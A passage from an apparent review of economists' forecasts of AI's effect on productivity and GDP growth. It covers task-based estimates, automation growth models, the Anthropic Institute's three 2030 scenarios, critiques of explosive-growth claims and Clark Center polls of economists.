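Other institutions soon adopted Acemoglu's method. Cunningham lists the inputs and results of several such estimates, including two for Europe. Misch and colleagues (2025), at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimated a gain of about 1% over five years. They stopped at five years because they thought the method could not capture AI's longer-run effects. In their preferred scenario, Luxembourg's gain was 2%, more than four times Romania's, because richer countries have more of the office work that AI affects. They also calculated that national and EU regulation could reduce Europe's gains by over 30%, assuming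 regulation halves AI's usefulness in the work it covers.

In a paper for a 2024 conference of the European Central Bank (ECB), Antonin Bergeaud estimated that AI could add about 0.3 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the euro area. TFP there had grown by only 0.5% a year over the previous decade, so this would raise the growth rate by more than half.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, published a projection to 2075 in September 2025. It assumes that AI could substantially affect 40% of American GDP and that using it will eventually be profitable in 23% of those cases, or about 10% of the economy. Savings in labour costs start at about 25% and grow to 40% over several decades. Productivity and GDP are then 1.5% higher by 2035 than they would be without AI, nearly 3% higher by 2055 and 3.7% higher by 2075. The projection is unusual in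 dating the peak of AI's effect on growth, which comes in 2032, when AI adds only 0.2 percentage points. In the final twenty years, AI adds less than 0.04 points a year.

The 2023 estimate by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek came before Acemoglu's and is far higher. Their 18% gain over ten years does not account for whether AI would be profitable to use. If AI were profitable for only 23% of cognitive work, as Acemoglu assumed for exposed tasks, the gain would fall to about 4%. At Aghion and Bunel's figure of 50%, it would be 9%. Goldman Sachs's 2023 estimate, about 1.5 points a year, is similarly high.

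| Estimate | Where | Main inputs | AI's effect per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, May 2023 | United States | 30% gain on 60% of the economy | 1.7 points of labour productivity, or about 2.7 if innovation also speeds up |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | United States | 20% exposed, AI pays for 23% of that, 27% labour saving | 0.07 points of TFP |
| Aghion and Bunel, June 2024 | United States | 60% exposed, AI pays for 50% of that, 40% labour saving | 0.68 points of TFP |
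| Bergeaud for the ECB, July 2024 | Euro area | Acemoglu's method, with about 17,000 tasks rated by GPT-4 and an adjustment for each country's readiness | 0.3 points of TFP |
| Filippucci and colleagues, November 2024 | United States | 30% gain, 23% or 40% of firms using AI | 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP |
| Misch and colleagues for the IMF, April 2025 | Europe | Acemoglu's method, with several scenarios for exposure | 0.2 points of productivity, for five years |
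| Filippucci and colleagues, June 2025 | G7 | 30% gain, 15% to 60% of firms using AI by 2034 | 0.2 to 1.3 points of labour productivity |
| Penn Wharton, September 2025 | United States | 40% exposed, AI pays for 23% of that, 25% labour saving rising to 40% | 0.15 points of productivity up to 2035 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, March 2026 | OECD and G20 | The G7 method, with trade added | 0.1 to 0.95 points of real income per person |
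| Filippucci and colleagues, May 2026 | United States | Separate gains for 65 industries | Up to 0.9 points of TFP |

Putting the results in the same unit narrows the range only a little. Acemoglu's 0.07 points of TFP is about 0.1 points of labour productivity, still less than a tenth of the estimate by Baily and his co-authors. Most of the difference comes from how much of the economy AI is expected to affect within ten years, which is 4.6% in Acemoglu's estimate, 30% (half of 60%) in Aghion and Bunel's, and 60% in the 2023 estimate.

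### What the method leaves out

These estimates are based largely on what the first wave of language models could do. The exposure ratings that Acemoglu and the OECD economists used describe what models could do in 2023, or what developers might build on top of them. Participants in the writing experiment used GPT-3.5 for tasks meant to take 20 to 30 minutes, and the programmers' assistant ran on a version of GPT-3. Acemoglu defends his ratings by saying they already allow for future software and advances in computer vision. That allowance covers better tools built around the 2023 models, but not the much more capable models that followed.

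Acemoglu's estimate depends heavily on the share of tasks for which using AI is profitable. If that were every task he counted as exposed, TFP would rise by 2.9% over ten years instead of 0.66%. If AI saved the same 14.4% of costs on every task in the economy, the gain would be about 1.4 points a year, twenty times his estimate. A forecaster who expects AI to become capable of most work by 2030 could therefore accept Acemoglu's method but reject his conclusion.

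Acemoglu's method could not produce explosive growth even if AI did all human work at no cost. Labour makes up 53.5% of costs, so by his formula TFP would rise by 53.5%, or 4.4% a year for ten years. The formula is not accurate for so large a change, but an exact calculation of the fall in costs still gives only about 8% a year. The method leaves out the feedback from output to investment that drives growth theorists' models. A low figure from this method is therefore not evidence that explosive growth is impossible, because the method would give a figure well below 30% a year whatever AI could do.

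Another objection is that the method treats AI as a one-time shock. Aghion and Bunel say that the extra growth from automating production ends once the whole economy has adopted AI, which makes AI resemble the light bulb in the comparison by Baily and colleagues. But if AI keeps improving, each new generation can affect more tasks and save more on the old ones, so the gains can continue.

Acemoglu's model allows for one part of this, which he calls the deepening of automation, where machines get better at work they already do. He left it out of his estimate because generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software had taken over. That is reasonable at the start of the decade, but later models may do the tasks AI has already automated better or more cheaply, and these gains could be substantial by the end of the decade.

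Economists can partly solve the problem by repeating the calculation as AI improves, but the results will still be too low if each new estimate assumes that AI has just stopped improving. On the other hand, in the summary of their work for the January 2026 session, Baily and his co-authors point out that trend growth already includes the benefits of earlier information technology, including machine learning. To raise growth above its trend, generative AI has to contribute more than those technologies did. So an estimate that AI will add 0.7 percentage points a year doesn't necessarily mean that measured growth will be 0.7 points faster than before.

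The method also misses products and kinds of work that do not exist yet. Penn Wharton warns that its projection leaves out new products and improvements in quality. Acemoglu agrees that new tasks could raise productivity considerably, but he expects some of them to be harmful, such as deepfakes, manipulative advertising and cyberattacks. Using an experiment with social media users, he roughly estimated that such activities could raise GDP by 2% while making people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72% of their consumption. Harmful products still count toward GDP, however, so the harm does not make leaving them out of a GDP forecast a smaller omission.

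Faster research may be the most important omission. Acemoglu acknowledged that AI could transform science, citing DeepMind's work on protein structures as an example. But in 2024 he judged such large-scale advances unlikely within ten years and left them out. Aghion and Bunel also left them out, because they could not quantify them. They therefore thought their estimate of 0.68 points might be a lower bound, since AI that helps produce ideas could raise the growth rate permanently. But they also saw reasons for caution. AI can propose millions of new materials, but someone still has to test them in a laboratory. And a few large technology companies already control much of the data and computing power AI needs, which could keep out innovative rivals and slow growth.

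In another paper at the January 2026 session, Bontadini and colleagues did include innovation. They estimated that AI will add up to one percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. This suggests that a forecast can allow for faster research without being extreme. But they based their assumptions on recent trends in investment and productivity, so their result cannot show what would happen if AI took over most research.

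Acemoglu has defended his estimate mainly by arguing that a small gain is still worth having. "I don't think we should belittle 0.5 percent in 10 years," he said in a remark quoted by Cunningham, though he added that it was disappointing compared with the industry's promises. MIT Sloan summarizes his forecast as a rise in GDP of about 1% over the decade, with AI profitably doing about 5% of tasks. In his article, he stresses that the inputs are very uncertain and calls the results suggestive.

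He does, however, expect the next ten years to look roughly as his calculation implies. The OECD economists make their estimates more clearly conditional. In their 2026 paper on trade, they write that growth could be faster still, and accelerate, if AI matched or surpassed people at all cognitive work, and they cite a 2025 OECD assessment that AI was still far from that point. So their estimate of less than one point a year is a forecast for a decade in which human-level AI does not arrive, and it does not include a probability that human-level AI will arrive.

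## Growth models in which AI takes over most work

Unlike task-based estimates, growth models include the feedback that occurs when extra output is invested in machines that produce still more output. With that feedback, textbook theory can produce growth of 10%, 20% or 30% a year. Economists who work with these models mostly agree on the mechanics but disagree about how fast AI will take over work and how much the remaining work will limit growth.

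### How textbook theory reaches double digits

Suppose an economy produces output Y from capital K and labour L, with technology A:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1 − α)

The exponent α is capital's share of income and also measures the share of work that machines do. When α is one third, doubling the number of machines raises output by only 26%, because the same number of people have to run them. Each round of investment yields less than the one before. If machines did 90% of the work, doubling them would raise output by 87%. If they did all of it, output would double, and the returns to investment would stop falling.

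With full automation, labour drops out of the formula and output is simply A × K. If people invest a fraction s of output, and a fraction d of the capital wears out each year, then:

growth = s × A − d

A is now the amount that a dollar's worth of machines produces in a year. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) value American capital at about 3.5 years of output, which means about 29 cents of annual output for each dollar of capital. If people invest a quarter of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, growth is 2.1%, no faster than today. Growth would be 10% if a dollar's worth of machines produced 60 cents a year, and 30%, the usual threshold for explosive growth, if it produced $1.40.

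Rapid growth therefore requires machines that both replace workers and earn back their cost quickly. Computer chips become obsolete much faster than buildings do. If 20% of capital had to be replaced each year instead of 5%, growth of 10% would require $1.20 of output per dollar of machines.

Research adds a second feedback. Suppose a dollar of machines produces 60 cents at first, and automated research raises that amount by 5% a year. Output then grows at an annual rate of 15% in the first year, 24% after ten years and 40% after twenty, even though research never speeds up. If the extra output also pays for more automated research, growth accelerates faster still. In a review of such models, Trammell and Korinek describe the two feedbacks as capital that can "self-replicate" and capital that can "self-improve". They conclude that sufficiently advanced AI would probably do both.

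### Why the last tasks matter so much

In the textbook formula, machines can fairly easily make up for a shortage of people. Most recent models make this harder by treating tasks as complements, with an elasticity of substitution below one, so a huge amount of one task cannot make up for a lack of another. Conversable Economist traces this idea of bottlenecks, or weak links, to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

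A simple case shows how strong the effect is. Suppose AI does a share s of all work, measured by its cost, for free, and everyone who used to do that work moves to the remaining tasks. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output per worker multiplies by:

(1 − s)^(−1 / (1 − σ))

| Share of work AI does for free | Output multiplies by (elasticity 0.5) | Output multiplies by (elasticity 0.2) |
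|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 30% | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 4 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 100 | 18 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 316 |

Most of the gain in output comes late in the process of automation. Free AI that does half of all work at most quadruples output, however capable it is at that half. Automating most of the remaining work has a far larger effect, because people can then concentrate on a few tasks. The tasks that AI can't yet do therefore delay fast growth more than they rule it out, unless people keep doing some of them permanently.

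These multiples are upper limits, because AI is not free and workers cannot change occupations immediately. At an elasticity of 0.2, automating half of all work would raise output by only 19% if no displaced workers moved into the remaining work, the same gain as in the illustrative calculation that Conversable Economist reported. If all of them moved, the gain would be 138%. A forecast can therefore depend as much on how easily workers change jobs as on what AI can do.

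Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity at 0.5, but they note that published estimates range from below one to above one. If it is above one, machines could make up for the missing human work, and the bottlenecks would hardly matter.

### Two models with near-complete automation

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) modelled what happens as AI takes over more tasks, possibly all of them. They ranked tasks by how much computation each requires, and assumed that the level of complexity AI can handle grows exponentially. In their business-as-usual scenario, some tasks are always too complex for AI, so automation never finishes. In the other two scenarios, AI can do every task after 20 years and after five years, respectively.

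Cunningham summarises their results. With full automation in 20 years, so around 2044, growth rises roughly tenfold to about 18% a year. With full automation in five years, output doubles every four years, which is about 19% a year. The two growth rates are almost the same, because once machines do everything, growth depends on how much they produce and how much people invest. The speed of automation mainly changes when fast growth begins, and Korinek and Suh assumed that speed. (Cunningham's table lists their result as 18 points of extra growth, but the addition to a 2% economy would be about 16.)

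In the 20-year scenario, everyone still has a job but wages fall by about 85%. Automation can raise wages as long as some work needs people, because labour is still scarce. Once machines can do all work, workers earn no more than a machine would cost to do the same job.

The GATE model, by Ege Erdil and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation Epoch AI, is designed to derive the pace of automation instead of assuming it. Investment buys computing power, which developers use to train and run AI. Better AI automates more tasks, which raises output and funds more investment. With the default settings, the world economy in the model is growing by 30% a year by 2035. No other model described here reaches explosive growth so soon.

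Fast growth starts well before full automation. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of economically useful tasks, but exceeding 30% a year requires automating about 50–70%. The table above suggests one reason growth can be so fast at 30% automation. Automating that share of tasks for free can double output at an elasticity of 0.5, and if that took four years, growth would average 19% a year. But growth would slow again if automation stopped there. The results also depend on the model's settings. Cunningham also quotes a GATE result in which growth is only 12% with 40% of tasks automated.

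GATE's weakest assumption is about investment. In the model, a single planner chooses how much to invest for the benefit of everyone over their lifetimes, and has no trouble raising the money. The planner would have spent about $25 trillion on AI in 2025, many times what companies actually spent. An economy of cautious investors would reach the same point later, if at all. GATE was intended for qualitative insights, and Erdil said he did not personally expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years. He expected such growth to take longer and had doubts about the model. The 30% figure should not be read as a forecast by economists in general either.

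### A slow acceleration

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford used similar theory and got a far slower result. They first measured how much automation had contributed to past growth. They found that the productivity of machines had grown at least five percentage points a year faster than that of people. A firm gains almost nothing when it first replaces a worker with a machine, because it switches when the two cost the same, but it gains later as the machine keeps improving. They calculated that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, there would have been almost no TFP growth from then to 2023.

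They then simulated the future, with automation speeding up both production and research. Growth accelerates for at least 75 years and reaches at least 5% a year in every scenario. But output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been at a constant growth rate, and 19% higher by 2060. These gains amount to an extra 0.2 percentage points of growth a year up to 2040, and about 0.7 points a year over the following two decades.

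Their simulations end very differently depending on whether machines eventually take over the last few tasks. If they do, income becomes infinite on a finite date, as in Jones's earlier theory with Aghion. If people keep a small set of tasks forever, growth eventually falls back to the slow rate at which people get better at those tasks. But these paths look much the same for the next 75 years. If the simulated pace is right, whether full automation is possible may therefore be a poor guide to growth in this century.

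The pace of automation is the weakest part of Jones and Tonetti's work. They asked ChatGPT what fraction of tasks each industry had automated at different times. In their slides, they estimate that around 2% of the remaining tasks were automated each year, and they call this measurement "heroic". At a steady 2%, automating half of today's remaining tasks would take 34 years. In January 2026 they described the paper as very preliminary and warned that its numbers would change. Another version adds a calibration in which AI automates tasks faster than the historical rate, based on the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast.

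*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* objects to calibrating such a model on the last 40 years or so. AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work, for example, which would change the relationship between research and new ideas that the model holds fixed. This is a strong objection to using the 4% as a forecast, but it does not undermine the historical finding that some 70 years of rapidly improving machines produced steady rather than explosive growth.

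In *AI and Our Economic Future*, published in the summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Jones describes one future in which AI greatly accelerates growth over the next 25 to 30 years and another in which it is business as usual. He considers both possible and expects something in between. He writes that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually removes nearly all the weak links.

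### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

Korinek and Jones, whose earlier models implied very different futures, then built one together with Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory, which the Anthropic Institute published as a working paper in September 2026. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models, so it has a stake in how people see AI's economic future. Korinek works there, and Jones went on leave from Stanford at the end of June 2026 to join as a paid employee, after his journal article had reached the proof stage. The paper carries a note that the views are the authors' own.

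The paper describes three scenarios for the United States up to 2030, called modest, substantial and extreme change. They are meant to show what different beliefs about AI would imply for growth and jobs. They are not forecasts, and the paper gives no probabilities for them.

The model has two groups of workers. About 62% are in cognitive occupations, which cover management, professional, sales and office work, and AI affects only their tasks. Each scenario starts from three assumptions: the share of the economy's tasks that AI can help with, how often people use it for those tasks, and how much more productive it makes them. Multiplying these by labour's 60% share of income gives the approximate gain in TFP. In the substantial scenario, the calculation is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%. (The 0.45 is in logarithms and corresponds to a productivity gain of 57%.)

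So far this is Hulten's theorem again, but the model also includes whether labour or capital does each task. A task stays with labour when AI assists a worker and passes to capital when AI does it alone. That shift makes it profitable to build more data centres and other equipment. The model also includes an assumption about how many new tasks appear for people as old ones disappear.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
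|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can help with | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | More than double |
| Share of AI's work that it does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
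| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Without AI, the economy in this model would grow 2% a year and unemployment would be 3.8%. The modest scenario roughly matches the estimates by Acemoglu and the OECD economists. The paper compares the substantial scenario to 2023 forecasts by Goldman Sachs and others. Growth of 5.4% would exceed the 4.7% that the American economy grew in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. The extreme scenario has no precedent in a rich country.

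The figures describe the start of January 2030, so the 15.4% growth takes place during 2029. The scenarios begin in mid-2026, when the authors estimate that AI could help with 14% of tasks and that people used it for a tenth of that work, or 1.4% of all work. Over the next three and a half years, this share would have to grow about threefold in the modest scenario, ninefold in the substantial one and 21-fold in the extreme one. The authors chose rates of use below the pace at which people have recently adopted leading language models, though they note that earlier technologies spread much more slowly.

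Unemployment arises in the model because wages and workers adjust slowly. As AI takes over cognitive tasks, firms need fewer people for them at current pay. Pay falls, but not fast enough to prevent layoffs. Jobs open up elsewhere, but switching occupations is assumed to become harder as more people try at once. In the extreme scenario, cognitive employment falls by 21.5% and pay in those jobs is 11.5% below what it would have been without AI. Pay in other occupations is 34% higher, because AI cannot do that work and the richer economy needs more of it. Workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, and owners of capital receive practically all of the gain.

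Much of the growth in the extreme scenario comes from building machines. TFP is 13% higher than it would be without AI, less than half of the gain in GDP, while the capital stock is 56% larger. The scenario assumes that higher returns raise the capital stock by more than five years of saving at historical rates could fund. The stated reason is that investors all over the world finance AI data centres, and builders can finish one in a year or two. If a lack of electricity, chips or finance delayed construction, the outcome in 2029 would be much less extreme, even with the same AI.

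Faster research contributes little. By 2030, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in the extreme scenario than without AI, because physical work still limits research and new ideas take decades to have their full effect. The authors think this is probably an underestimate. They leave out some of the feedback between research and automation, so their model cannot produce a runaway acceleration. They also leave out recessions, financial crises, catastrophes and advances in robotics. The omission of robotics is the main reason they stop at 2030.

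Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lets readers enter their own assumptions. It also reports the results of entering answers from 10,980 American adults surveyed in August 2026. The median answers produced an economy close to the substantial scenario, with GDP about 8% higher by 2030. But opinions varied widely, and about 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time, even on tasks that suit it.

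The scenarios barely differ before 2028, so they are hard to test early. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek expects the next year or two to show how fast AI is improving and spreading. But other economic shocks could hide the early signs.

In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, Cambridge, 3 December 2026), the economist Diane Coyle objects to this whole approach, arguing that studies like this one look only at supply. They estimate how much more the economy could produce, but rarely examine what people would want the extra output for. In her view, growth comes from problems that people still want solved, and a technology that has solved its problem becomes cheap and stops driving growth. In the mid-19th century, people had to work three hours to pay for an hour of good reading light. By the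 late 20th century, they had to work less than half a second. Electricity generation is now only about 2% of British GDP. She expects AI's share of the economy to shrink in the same way, while companies compete more on trust and human relationships.

Part of Coyle's objection is Baumol's effect, which the model already includes because its elasticity is below one. But the model does not cover what people will want in future, or any fall in demand as workers lose their jobs. Coyle gives no growth figure of her own. Her argument applies better to the decades after AI has become cheap than to the years when its price is falling, since electricity and printing both changed the economy enormously before they came to seem unimportant.

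### Which assumptions produce which dates

The growth rates in these models differ mainly because their authors assume different speeds of automation.

| Model | Pace of automation | Growth and date |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh, fast scenario | Every task within five years of 2024 | About 19% a year from around 2029 |
| Korinek and Suh, main scenario | Every task within 20 years of 2024 | About 18% a year by around 2044 |
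| GATE, default settings | Most tasks within two decades, driven by investment in computing | 30% a year by 2035 |
| Jones and Tonetti | Starts from the historical pace, then speeds up | 0.2 extra points a year to 2040, eventually at least 5% a year |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 4% of work done with AI by 2030 | 2.4% in 2029 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 12% of work done with AI by 2030 | 5.4% in 2029 |
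| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 30% of work done with AI by 2030 | 15.4% in 2029 |

The last three rows use the same equations, elasticity and supply of capital. Only the assumptions about AI and the job market change, and growth rises from 2.4% to 15.4%. An economist can use such a model to learn what would have to happen for growth to reach 15% by a certain year, but she needs evidence about AI, firms and consumers from outside the model to judge whether it will happen.

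### Moll and Imas's case for 4–5%

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (September 2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that standard theory allows explosive growth, and that a textbook model with some innocent-looking numbers is enough to produce it. They are also very optimistic about AI and believe that an explosion in its capabilities has already begun. But they consider growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years, and call 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline. Moll has bet money on a related claim in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026).

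They stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that they are not making a forecast. Growth of 4–5% would still be two to three points above the current American rate, a much larger boost than almost any task-based estimate implies.

Moll and Imas recommend first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. They suspect most people would give lower answers this way. The exercise also shows that a slow start requires much faster growth later. If output is to rise tenfold in 15 years but grows only 2% a year for the first five, it has to grow almost 25% a year for the next ten.

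In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI who also worked on GATE, responded to the general objection that such growth is unheard of. He pointed out that growth had accelerated before, with farming and again with the industrial revolution, and that poorer countries had often grown by more than 10% a year while catching up with richer ones. Those countries show that an economy can build and reorganise at that speed, but they could copy existing technology and methods from elsewhere, which a country at the frontier can't do.

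According to Moll and Imas, double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold together, and each could fail even if AI becomes extremely capable.

These models assume fast automation across the whole economy, and they treat adding AI as different from adding a million new workers. Automation may not have to reach the whole economy for growth to rise sharply. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth passes 15% while AI does 30% of the work and no physical tasks. But AI's share of the work has to rise from 1.4% to 30% in three and a half years, and it remains doubtful that automation could happen that fast. Governments might also slow it down. Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), accept that regulation could prevent a tenfold rise in growth. They doubt that the regulation would last, because countries would have to coordinate for a long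 time while the rewards for not cooperating grew and AI became cheaper to train.

People must also keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. Moll and Imas expect much spending to go instead to messy jobs that AI cannot fully take over, services that people value for the human contact, and goods that need scarce physical inputs. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that such bottleneck arguments often come without numbers. If AI did half of all work for free and never touched the other half, output could still quadruple at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Spread over 15 years, that would add almost 10% a year to ordinary growth. At an elasticity of 0.2, it would add about 6%. Real gains would be smaller, since AI costs money and workers take time to move. Bottlenecks could well keep growth near 4–5%, but only if they are fairly strong, and economists have not settled how strong they are.

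The next assumption is that someone buys the output and that firms invest to produce it. Whatever an economy produces also becomes someone's income, so the money to buy it exists. In the extreme scenario, though, income from capital rises by 81% while total pay hardly changes, so the outcome depends on what owners do with their gains. Demand holds up if they invest in more machines, but they may not do so if they expect few customers. Erdil and Besiroglu found that their results hold even with delays in investment, given realistic numbers. A lasting shortage of customers would be a bigger problem than delays, but most of these models assume that no such shortage occurs.

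Moll and Imas also list AI-enabled cyberattacks, which could destroy economic value, and Jones includes them among the catastrophic risks of advanced AI. But they would probably hold growth down year after year only if they kept getting worse. A loss of 5% of GDP that recurs every year makes the economy smaller but lowers its growth rate only in the first year. To cut growth from 15% to 10% for a decade, the damage would have to rise every year until it exceeded a third of output. Damage on that scale would be closer to a breakdown of essential systems than to the ordinary losses from crime.

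The last assumption is that AI automates research and technology improves explosively. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find supports doubts about this. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* cites research showing that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. The usual reply is that AI could expand research far faster. Doubling every 13 years requires only 5.5% annual growth, while the computing power in leading AI systems has doubled about every six months over the past decade, according to figures Cunningham quotes from Korinek and Suh. However, not all of that computing power would go into research, and laboratory experiments would not speed up as much.

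Growth can also reach double digits without an explosion in research. In the extreme scenario, it does so almost entirely through automation and investment, while ideas grow only 2% a year. Moll and Imas's claim that all five assumptions must hold is therefore too strong for a brief burst of growth above 10%. The claim is more convincing for growth that stays above 10% for a decade or more, because the gains from automating existing work eventually run out, and better technology would then have to keep growth that high.

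## Opinion polls of economists

Growth models estimate how fast an economy could grow if AI took over most work, but they don't measure how many economists expect that to happen. Opinion polls cover far more economists, most of whom have never built such a model. The best-documented polls come from the Clark Center for Global Markets at the University of Chicago, which regularly surveys more than 80 prominent economists on a US and a European panel. Panellists vote on a statement and can add a comment.

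### The 2023 polls

In 2023 the Center gave both panels two statements about AI. The first was that using AI "over the next ten years" would bring "a substantial increase in the growth rates of real per capita income" in the United States and Western Europe during "the subsequent two decades" (about 2033 to 2053). The second was that AI's impact on those growth rates would be "substantially bigger" than the internet's had been over the previous two decades.

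The Clark Center's *AI and Productivity Growth* reports the US votes. On the first statement, 18 economists agreed, 19 were uncertain and only Nordhaus disagreed. On the second, eight agreed, five disagreed and 25 were uncertain.

Each panellist also gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, and the Center weights the votes by these scores. On the first statement, the weighted shares are 46% agree (79 out of a total score of 173), 50% uncertain and 4% disagree, almost the same as the unweighted shares. On the second statement, the weighted shares are 20% agree, 69% uncertain and 11% disagree.

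The weighting can produce odd results, because panellists express doubt in different ways. Caroline Hoxby of Stanford voted "uncertain" with a score of 10, explaining that she was confident the matter was uncertain. Christian Leuz of Chicago Booth, on the European panel, voted "agree" with a score of only 2, because he did not know how large the increase would be. If Hoxby had given a score of 1, "agree" would have finished slightly ahead of "uncertain" on the US panel.

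European economists answered similarly. In the European edition of the Clark Center's *AI and Productivity Growth*, 17 of the 39 voters agreed with the first statement, one of them strongly, and 21 were uncertain. Nicholas Bloom of Stanford strongly disagreed, arguing that growth had slowed since the 1950s despite many amazing innovations. His confidence score of 10 gave him 5% of the total weight, about twice his share of the votes. On the comparison with the internet, five agreed, three disagreed and 31 were uncertain.

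An economist who expected transformative AI within about ten years should have agreed with both statements. Only five Americans and three Europeans did, about 10% of the 77 who voted. Of the 18 Americans who expected a substantial increase in growth, three thought AI would not outdo the internet and ten were uncertain. So very few panellists can have thought transformative AI was likely by the early 2030s. More may have considered it possible, because someone who gave it a one-in-three chance could reasonably have voted "uncertain" both times.

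The internet is also hard to use as a benchmark because economists still disagree about how much it raised productivity, as Leuz and Olivier Blanchard of the Peterson Institute both pointed out. Three Americans, including Acemoglu, were uncertain about the first statement but agreed with the second. Those answers are consistent if they thought the internet did little to raise productivity.

### What "substantial" and "uncertain" mean

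Since September 2022, the Clark Center has defined a substantial effect as one that makes "a difference that matters for the behavior involved" (*European Economic Experts Panel*). This definition suits questions about a particular behaviour, such as whether a fuel tax would change how much people drive. But the growth of a whole economy does not involve one particular behaviour, so each panellist has to choose a threshold for what counts as substantial.

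Comments from a later European poll give an idea of where those thresholds lie. Blanchard agreed that the increase would be substantial, and thought it more likely than not that AI would add at least half a percentage point to productivity growth. Ricardo Reis of the London School of Economics called an increase of 0.6 to 1.3 points "significant". Antonio Fatás of the business school INSEAD expected somewhat faster growth, but not a large enough increase to call "substantial".

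The Center's polls show whether economists expect AI to help growth noticeably, but not whether they expect it to transform the economy. An economist who expects AI to add half a percentage point to annual growth can cast the same vote as one who expects growth of 30% a year. Karger and colleagues later asked economists for growth rates instead.

Panellists also had to choose a baseline for the increase in growth. Jan Eeckhout of UPF Barcelona was sure that growth would be higher with AI than without it, but not that it would be higher than in past decades. John Vickers of Oxford assumed that the statement referred to growth relative to a world without AI. Because population ageing and other forces are slowing growth, AI could add a percentage point a year and growth might still be no faster than in past decades.

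The "uncertain" answers covered at least as many different views. Karl Whelan of University College Dublin thought the effect was probably positive but did not know whether it would be substantial. Eric Maskin of Harvard expected a "very substantial" increase eventually and was unsure only about when. David Autor of MIT thought AI might speed up science but might also cause social chaos, so he was unsure whether the overall effect would be good. Hoxby had seen no analysis that convinced her. Maskin and Whelan both appear as "uncertain" in the published totals, although Maskin's view is close to a forecast of transformative AI without a date and Whelan's is compatible with AI making almost no difference.

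### The poll of late 2025

In late 2025 the Clark Center asked both panels about growth again, but over a different period. The statement in its US poll was that adopting AI would substantially raise the growth of income per person in the same countries "over the next ten years". The table compares the weighted results, from the Center's summary *AI and Growth*, with those from 2023.

| Panel | Period of faster growth | Economists | Agree or strongly agree | Uncertain | Disagree or strongly disagree |
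|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2023 | About 2033 to 2053 | 38 | 46% | 50% | 4% |
| US, late 2025 | About 2025 to 2035 | 45 | 46% | 47% | 8% |
| Europe, 2023 | About 2033 to 2053 | 39 | 42% | 53% | 5% |
| Europe, late 2025 | About 2025 to 2035 | 42 | 44% | 50% | 6% |

The shares hardly moved. On a panel this small, the rise in American disagreement from 4% to 8% amounts to about two people.

Agreement stayed stable even though the second poll asked about a different period, so some panellists may have come to expect the gains sooner. Barry Eichengreen of Berkeley agreed with the 2023 statement, commenting that 2033 to 2053 seemed about right, given how long people took to adapt to earlier general-purpose technologies. On that view, most of the gains would come too late to count in the second poll. If many of those who agreed in 2023 had thought the same and not changed their minds, agreement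 should have fallen.

The evidence for such a shift is weak, however, because several panellists seem to have misread the 2023 statement. Bloom objected that ten years was far too soon for any big invention to change GDP, and Maskin wrote that the increase might take longer than ten years, although the statement allowed for thirty. Steven Kaplan of Chicago Booth also commented on the next ten years. They may have read the second poll as a repeat of the first. The nearer period could also fit the views of economists who expect an early one-time gain, as in the Penn Wharton projection.

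The panels had changed as well. In the second poll, 34 of the 45 Americans and 32 of the 42 Europeans had also voted in 2023. The second European poll did not include Bloom or Xavier Freixas, the only two panellists who had felt strongly about the first statement in 2023.

### Economists who answered twice

Blanchard became more optimistic. In 2023 he was uncertain, because apparent breakthroughs had not always raised measured productivity. By late 2025 he agreed, and estimated at least half a point.

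Reis voted "uncertain" in 2023 with a score of 9, saying that estimates of how quickly new technologies affect growth are very imprecise. In the Clark Center's second European poll, he still stressed the uncertainty but now thought that the speed of adoption, the effects on individual firms and useful models supported his range of 0.6 to 1.3 points. That range is similar to the OECD's estimates for G7 countries and far below explosive growth.

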